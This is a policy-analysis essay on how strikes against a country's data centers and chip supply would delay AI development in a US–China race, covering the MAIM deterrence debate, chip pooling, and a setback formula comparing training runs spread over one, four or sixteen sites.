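An attack on chip supply does no damage at first but leaves the country much worse off after two years. In the study, the longest delay from such an attack was almost ten times the longest from striking data centers. Only a few factories make and package the most advanced chips, and by the study's estimate, losing them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new computing power for years.

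An attack on chip supply works best years before superintelligence, when a country still has to acquire most of the chips it will need, and does little to a project that already has enough chips.

Attacking existing sites and chip supply together added little to the longest delay, but it kept the attack effective until later in the race. After losing most of its existing chips, the defender would depend on new ones again, so losing the factories would still delay it.

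Repeated strikes caused the longest delays. In this scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing computing power and then 90 percent of what the defender adds each month, while the chip factories are also out of action. Only about 1 percent of the originally planned additions survive. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns in research, each chip lost slows research more when fewer remain.

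### One to five years

The author concludes that strikes on computing power would delay a determined country by roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario. By then, the defender would have most of the chips it needed, and AI systems would be improving the software quickly.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that allows a rough check of the study's figures: a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a country that permanently lost 90 percent of its computing power would fall one to two years behind. If the rule also held for larger differences, a hundredfold cut would set it back two to four years. These estimates are close to the study's, although the rule was meant for comparing two countries that can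 learn from each other's advances.

Even these delays would be hard to achieve. The author estimates that an attacker would have to hit at least several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, possibly before it had good evidence that superintelligence was close. This would be harder for China, because the United States has far more computing power and China's forces are less able to strike at long range. An attack on the American chip supply would also leave China with fewer advanced chips.

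China could try to disrupt the supply without bombing anything. Lawfare argues that China might try to slow American progress if it believed a breakthrough was near, and notes that it has already pressured sensitive American supply chains in response to technology restrictions.

### Whether the defender would keep building

The model assumes that the defender keeps adding computing power at the pace it planned before the attack. The author acknowledges that strikes would frighten private investors and insurers, and that the government might have to pay for construction.

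If the strike in the table hit only existing sites but still halved new construction, the country would have 60 units after one year instead of 110, and 160 after two years instead of 310. Regaining the original 100 units would take about 18 months instead of 11. Amazon's caution about rebuilding in the Gulf suggests a slowdown is plausible, and the wait for large electrical transformers could cause one even if money were plentiful.

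*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect delays. It maps how a country's AI capability depends on accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A shortage of any of these encourages investment, but each takes a different amount of time to expand, and the scarcest one eventually halts growth. A country might replace its chips but lack the power or water to run them. If shortages last too long, demand may fall, and then investment.

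The model is symmetrical, so each country can build up its own resources while trying to degrade its rival's. Besides military strikes, the methods include cyberattacks, economic pressure, and information campaigns that amplify local opposition to data centers and the power projects that supply them. An attacker could use these other methods to slow rebuilding without launching more missiles.

Clancy and Naugle didn't estimate how long any of this would delay a project. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, and they plan to build a numerical simulation later. Their paper therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the one-to-five-year range, but it suggests that chips may not be what limits recovery. They also left poisoned training data and tampering with the chip supply for future work, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber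 operations*.

However, an attack might persuade a government to build faster than it had planned. The government would be more likely to succeed if money had been the main constraint before the attack than if factories and power suppliers were already working at full capacity.

### Progress on the surviving machines

More efficient software can make up for lost chips. Suppose a project keeps a quarter of its computing power and gets no replacements, but its software becomes twice as efficient every year. After two years it would have as much effective computing power as before the strike. If the lack of chips slowed research so that each doubling took 18 months, recovery would take three years.

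The study allows for this slowdown, but its size is uncertain. Human researchers can keep working on ideas with few chips, but may not be able to test them at full scale. AI systems that do research are more vulnerable, because they run on the same kind of chips that the attack destroyed. If they were doing most of the research, a strike would take away both the researchers and the computing power for their experiments.

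The expectation of rapid software progress near the end is also explicitly conditional on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. If software improved more slowly, the defender would have to wait for replacement chips, and the delay could exceed three years. The target would also have been further away to begin with.

In the model, strikes remove only computing power, so the defender keeps its staff, code and past discoveries. This assumption is reasonable for an attack on data centers if the developer has stored copies of its work elsewhere.

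### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A government could also take chips from other users and give them to its leading AI developer. In the study, that developer receives 90 percent of the country's surviving computing power and of any built afterward. It stops serving customers and uses all of its chips for research and training.

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power. The leading developer owns 25 and uses 37 percent of them to serve customers, the share the study assumes at the outset, which leaves about 16 for research and training. A strike then destroys 80 percent of every company's computing power, leaving the country with 20 units and the leading developer with five of those. If the government gives the developer 90 percent of what remains in the country, it has 18 units for research and training, slightly more than before the strike.

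In the study's results, concentrating a country's chips in one project almost canceled the delay from a combined attack on existing sites and chip supply. After an attack on chip supply alone, it could give the leading developer more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American developer if the US government responded by concentrating the country's chips in one project.

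*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that China could match the largest American training runs despite having much less computing power overall, if it gave enough chips to a single laboratory. This supports the idea that the concentration of a country's computing power can matter more than the total.

But a government that concentrates its chips before a strike can't do so again afterward. The paper acknowledges that the fears that might lead a rival to attack could also lead the defender to take over its AI industry beforehand. If the government in the example had already given its leading developer 90 units, the same strike would leave that developer with 18, and other developers would have almost nothing left to take. The delay would then be much closer to the figures without pooling.

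### If the chips could not work together

Handing over ownership of scattered chips doesn't make them work as one system. The chips may differ in design, as they do in China's computing centers, and the links between their sites may be too slow for conventional training. The model doesn't appear to include any deduction for these problems, beyond leaving 10 percent of the country's computing power outside the project.

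Methods such as DiLoCo could help with slow links, though developers would need to prepare the software before an attack. A government would also face legal and practical obstacles, such as having to move other companies' work off the machines and give engineers secure access to them.

If pooling failed completely, the leading developer would have only its own surviving chips. In the example, it would have five units instead of 18, less than a third of what it had used for research and training. The delay would return to roughly what the study found without concentration.

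The delay could be even longer if the developer couldn't combine its own surviving sites. Suppose its final training run had been using ten units and had 100 days left. With 18 pooled units working at full efficiency, it could finish on time and still run experiments. If the largest site available to it had only two units, the same work would take 500 days without new chips or better software. A strike that destroyed the largest sites first would therefore do more harm than one would expect from the national total.

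Even then, the remaining chips could do experiments and other work that is easy to divide among sites. A partial failure of pooling would mostly delay the final run while research continued. Better algorithms might later reduce the computing power needed for the final run, so the total delay could be well under the extra 400 days in the example.

### Whether a delay is enough

Before the strike study quantified the delay, critics of MAIM had argued that sabotage would only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and could go back to an earlier checkpoint if a rival tampered with a run.

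Attacks on the hardware have trouble reaching enough of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 percent of the chips in a 100-day training run, the rest could finish it in about 112 days. AI projects may also use several kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and operators could switch off the power before an attack spread to all the hardware. MIRI expects missiles and drones to have similar difficulty hitting enough sites.

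Abecassis also drew on tabletop exercises in which players represented the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes slowed progress but never stopped it, though Abecassis acknowledged that this was a limited sample.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise argue that a country could rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere or decentralize it. A sufficiently motivated government might also put data centers underground. An attacker that doubted its chances of success would struggle to make a convincing threat.

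The strike study supports these critics, but it isn't fully independent of them. Delaney mentored its author, and Abecassis provided feedback.

A defender of MAIM, writing as someone involved in the original paper, commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article that states can already cripple projects that need enormous concentrations of computing power. The commenter argued that a push to automate AI research would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. They conceded that uncertainty about whether attacks would work makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but considered this a problem for the future because security is currently poor and there are few frontier data centers.

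Much of the disagreement is about what a delay must accomplish. MIRI doubts that postponing a chance at world dominance would deter a highly motivated state, although a cautious government might not want to risk losing a huge investment. A delay could matter more if the race were close. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If a strike set the leading American project back by a year and left China's projects unharmed, China would take the lead. The United States could respond by attacking Chinese data centers, which would delay China too and might give both countries time to negotiate.

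The strike study's author doubts that this time would be well spent. An attack would convince the defender that it faced an immediate threat, and the defender might then move its AI work to dispersed, fortified sites under military control. The author thinks cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still deter a state, but their effects on AI development are also largely unknown.

MIRI proposes acting earlier, by limiting advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centers. This fits the study's finding that attacks on chip supply are much less effective once a project has the chips it needs.

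In a reply, the defender of MAIM agrees that dispersed or fortified computing would weaken deterrence. States that valued their mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their chips centralized and disclose the chips' locations, or they could threaten to attack a large underground data center before it was finished. The defender also suggests that if AI became important enough to national security, states might regard a rival's attempt to disperse or fortify its computing as an act of war.

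## What one strike would cost projects with one, four and sixteen sites

The study of strikes on national computing power estimated the delay to a whole country. A much simpler calculation shows how the damage to a single training run depends on the number of sites and how quickly the owner can replace lost chips. It uses round numbers and is an illustration, not a forecast.

### The setback formula

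Let q be the share of the run's computing power that a strike disables, T the days of training left at full speed, and R the days until the project has replaced what it lost. Then

setback = progress since the last surviving copy + restart time + the smaller of R × q and T × q ÷ (1 − q).

The last term is the cost of lost capacity, and it depends on whether the replacements arrive before or after the run ends.

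If they arrive before the end, the project loses a share q of each day's work for R days, so it falls R × q days behind before returning to full speed.

If the run ends first, the surviving chips do all the remaining work at 1 − q times the original speed. Work that would have taken T days therefore takes T ÷ (1 − q) days, a delay of T × q ÷ (1 − q) days.

Replacements arrive in time only if R is less than T ÷ (1 − q). R × q is the smaller of the two amounts in exactly those cases, so the smaller amount is always the right answer.

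### Results for different layouts

Suppose a strike comes 40 days into a 100-day run, so T is 60 days. The table gives the delay from lost capacity alone, assuming the sites are equal in size. An R of 540 days represents a developer that has to rebuild, and an R of 60 days represents one that can take over other computers.

| Sites disabled | Share lost | Setback if R = 540 | Setback if R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
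| The only site | 100% | 540 days | 60 days |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 20 days | 15 days |
| 1 of 16 | 6.25% | 4 days | 4 days |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 60 days | 30 days |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 180 days | 45 days |

A project that loses one of four sites can finish its 60 days of work in 80 days without any new chips. If replacements take longer than that, the run is unaffected by whether they take three months or five years. A project that loses its only site can't resume until replacements arrive.

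That wait could be much longer than 540 days. If a single-site project had to wait the average 128 weeks for a large transformer, its setback would rise to about 900 days. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the wait for the biggest units at three to five years. A four-site project's setback would still be 20 days.

The timing of the strike also matters more for a project with several sites. Losing one of four sites would delay a 100-day run by about 33 days if the strike came at the start, but by only about three days if 10 days of work remained. A project with one site would lose 540 days in both cases.

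When sites differ in size, the setback depends on which one is hit. If a run used both of Microsoft's Fairwater campuses and R were 540, losing Atlanta, which has about 63 percent of their combined capacity, would set the run back 102 days. Losing a campus with 90 percent of a run's chips would set it back 486 days, almost as much as losing all of them.

### Lost progress

The examples leave out the first two terms of the formula because those terms are small for a well-prepared project. A project that saved checkpoints off-site every hour would lose little more than an hour of progress. If a single-site project kept its only checkpoints at the site that was destroyed, it would also have to repeat the first 40 days of training, for a total setback of 580 days.

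The formula slightly underestimates the delay when a project loses a lot of progress but keeps some of its chips, because repeating the lost work also takes longer with fewer chips. If a project lost one of four sites and every usable checkpoint, it would have 100 days of work left, which would take 133 days at three quarters of full speed. It would finish 73 days late, while the formula gives 60.

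### Replacements that arrive in stages

The formula also assumes that all the replacement capacity arrives on one day. If the owner rebuilt a destroyed campus in stages, at the pace of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, and used each building as soon as it opened, it would take about 750 days to complete training that the full campus could have done in 60 days, a setback of about 690 days.

Taking over another company's computers could be much faster but might replace only part of the loss. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to give Anthropic all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic would receive more than 220,000 GPUs within the month. Less than a year earlier, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) had called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google's. So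 a developer could conceivably get a very large cluster in 30 days and spend another 30 moving its training run there.

But Colossus 1 has only about a quarter of Abilene's computing power. If a project lost an Abilene-sized campus and resumed on Colossus 1 after 30 days, its last 60 days of work would take 240 days. Counting the 30-day pause, it would finish 210 days late instead of 60. Future runs may be even harder to move. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected from current trends that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 GPUs, about nine times the capacity of Colossus 1.

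Borrowed chips speed up training only if the training method can use them efficiently. In one experiment in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, doubling the number of learners during about half of the computation cut training time by 25 percent. Conventional training took 2 percent longer with the same extra chips than without them, because it had to copy the model to the new machines and exchange gradients over slower links. A developer could avoid much of this problem by taking over one large cluster instead of many small ones.

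### Speed and survival

Spreading a run over several sites slows it down even if nobody attacks. If it adds 5 days to a 100-day run, the most Epoch AI allowed in its 23-site design, the developer would lose 50 days over ten runs without an attack.

Dispersal pays off, on average, when the setback it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of a strike, is greater than the added training time. The break-even chance is therefore

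added days ÷ (setback with one site − setback with four sites).

For a developer that has to rebuild, this is 5 ÷ (540 − 20), or about 1 percent per run. For one that can take over other computers, it is 5 ÷ (60 − 15), or about 11 percent. If the developer trained continuously, these would correspond to about 3.5 and 35 percent per year. (The calculation ignores the small effect of the slowdown on the 60 days of work remaining.)

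The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even chance if R = 540 | Break-even chance if R = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 added days, one of four sites lost | 1.0% | 11% |
| 10 added days | 1.9% | 22% |
| 5 added days plus 6 to make up for lower model quality | 2.1% | 24% |
| The attacker disables two sites | 1.0% | 17% |
| The attacker disables three sites | 1.4% | 33% |
| Half of all attacks disable all four sites | 1.9% | 22% |
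| Every attack disables all four sites | Never pays off | Never pays off |

The six days for lower quality are a rough estimate for DiLoCo with four learners, based on tests with much smaller models. By the same reasoning, a project with eight sites might need an extra 25 days per run. The break-even chance would then be about 5 percent for a developer that had to rebuild and 48 percent for one that could take over other computers.

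Using the grid's spare capacity could add to the lost training time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American power systems could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to reduce their use for 22 hours a year. That is about six hours per site in a 100-day run. If four sites had to pause at different times and each pause stopped the whole run, the run would lose one more day. Elastic training would reduce this loss by letting the other sites continue.

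Some developers might lose almost nothing by spreading training across sites. At the goodput rates in Google's simulations of 150,000 chips, 100 days of useful training would take 114 days with elastic data parallelism and 104 with Decoupled DiLoCo using four learners. The gain comes from using separate learners, which could all be on one campus. But a developer that already used them to cope with chip failures would have less extra work to do to move them to different sites.

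Going from four sites to sixteen would help much less than going from one to four. If R were 540, losing one site would set the project back four days instead of 20. Even if the additional sites lengthened the run by only one day, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of a strike exceeded about 6 percent. Sixteen sites would be more useful against an attacker able to hit several, since losing four of sixteen would be no worse than losing one of four.

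The break-even figures also assume that a four-site project is as likely to suffer a strike as a one-site project. Building more sites could attract fewer attacks, because each attack would achieve less, or it could leave some sites with weaker defenses. If each of the four sites were as likely to be hit as the single campus, there would be about four times as many successful strikes. For a developer that could replace lost chips in 60 days, four strikes that each set it back 15 days would do as much damage as one that set it back 60, so dispersal would not reduce the average loss. For a developer that had to rebuild, the break-even chance would still be only about 1.1 percent per site.

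A government in a close race might care less about the average delay than about avoiding a very long one. If the United States is about six months ahead of China, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated, a 540-day setback to the leading American project would more than erase that lead. With four sites, the project could lose two and still be ahead, but losing three would delay it by 180 days, about the whole lead. The government might therefore accept a 5-day delay in every training run even if it thought a strike was less than 1 percent likely.

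### Measured, simulated and guessed inputs

| Input | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Progress since the last copy | Companies save to remote storage about every half hour to two hours, but none has published a schedule for full off-site copies | Measured for storage, guessed for off-site copies |
| Restart time | Meta shut down one of twelve replicas, and the run stalled for about three minutes | Measured for one replica, guessed for a whole site |
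| Share lost (q) | Estimates of campus capacity from satellite images and permits | Estimated for real campuses, assumed for equal sites |
| Days left (T) | None needed | Chosen for the example |
| Rebuilding time (R = 540) | Construction times of new campuses | Estimated for new construction, guessed for rebuilding after an attack |
| Takeover time (R = 60) | One peacetime deal | Guessed |
| Added training time | Epoch AI's design limit of 5 percent and NVIDIA's test between two cities | Calculated for 23 sites, measured for a small run |
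| Goodput after chip failures | Google's models of large clusters | Simulated |
| Model quality | Comparisons with up to about 10 billion parameters | Measured on small models, guessed for frontier models |
| Chance and size of an attack | No usable record | Guessed |

The cases differ most in replacement time. Epoch AI found that large American campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, counting cooling, although some of the dates were projections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about two years for Abilene. An R of 540 days is near the faster end of this range, which seems reasonable if a government gives the project priority, but less so if the owner has to wait for transformers.

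These construction times are approximate. When there is no direct evidence that a building is operating, Epoch AI assumes it starts 150 days after workers finish the roof, or later if its power or cooling equipment is still missing. An error of a few months would noticeably change the setback for a project with one site, but not the 20-day result for a project with four.

The Gulf strikes support both a long and a short replacement time. Amazon's damaged buildings were still out of service after more than eight months, but Amazon said many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. A frontier developer would need far more computers than those customers did, so its replacement time would probably fall between the two.

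The options for replacing a lost site also differ by country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A Chinese developer that lost a campus as large as Colossus 2 would need about 14 replacements the size of Horinger. The links between those sites and their mix of chips would matter as much as who owned the sites.

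The added training time is less disputed. NVIDIA and Google found little or no slowdown when they trained models across distant sites, but both experiments were far smaller than a frontier run.

The assumption that a strike would disable only one site has the weakest support. Iran damaged several AWS availability zones, and according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. The MX planners assumed the Soviet Union would attack every shelter if it had enough warheads. If a country had several campuses far apart, the number lost would depend on the attacker's weapons, the defenses and how large a war the attacker would risk. None of the cases provides a way to estimate that number.

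### What the formula leaves out

The setback counts only the delay to the run in progress. If a project lost one of four sites and waited 540 days for a replacement, it would finish that run only 20 days late, but it would then have three quarters of its original capacity for another 460 days. Over the 540 days, it would lose the equivalent of 135 days of work at full capacity, a quarter of what it would lose if all its chips were destroyed. For the project's later models, the advantage of having four sites would therefore be much smaller than a comparison of the 20-day and 540-day delays implies.

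A developer could also keep the current run on schedule by cutting back on experiments. Suppose it uses half of its chips for the run and half for experiments, then loses a quarter of the total. If it moves enough chips from experiments to the run, there is no delay under the formula, but researchers have half as many chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how this kind of shortage could slow progress in algorithms. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The model excludes the possibility that AI could keep accelerating its own research without more chips.

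A model that arrives 540 days late may also be worth much less, because the largest campuses would have about six times as much computing power by then if they kept growing at the recent pace. The developer might abandon the old run and start a larger one, in which case the setback would no longer measure how long it took to get a competitive model.

A strike could kill or injure staff, and others might leave. Spare chips would be of limited use without engineers who knew how to move the run to them, and the formula includes no time for hiring or training replacements. Rebuilding would also be difficult. Abilene needed a few thousand construction workers, and many workers might refuse to work at a site that an enemy had attacked.

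R also depends on whether anyone will pay to rebuild under the threat of another attack. If nervous investors or a cautious owner doubled the rebuilding time, a single-site project would be 1,080 days behind. With four sites, the current run would still finish only 20 days late, but the project might never regain its full capacity.

Political decisions could outweigh all of these effects. A government might respond to an attack by taking chips from other companies and paying for faster construction, which would reduce R. It might instead agree to limits on AI in exchange for an end to the war, or decide that the project was not worth the risk of another strike. After either of those decisions, the run might never finish, even if most of its chips had survived.
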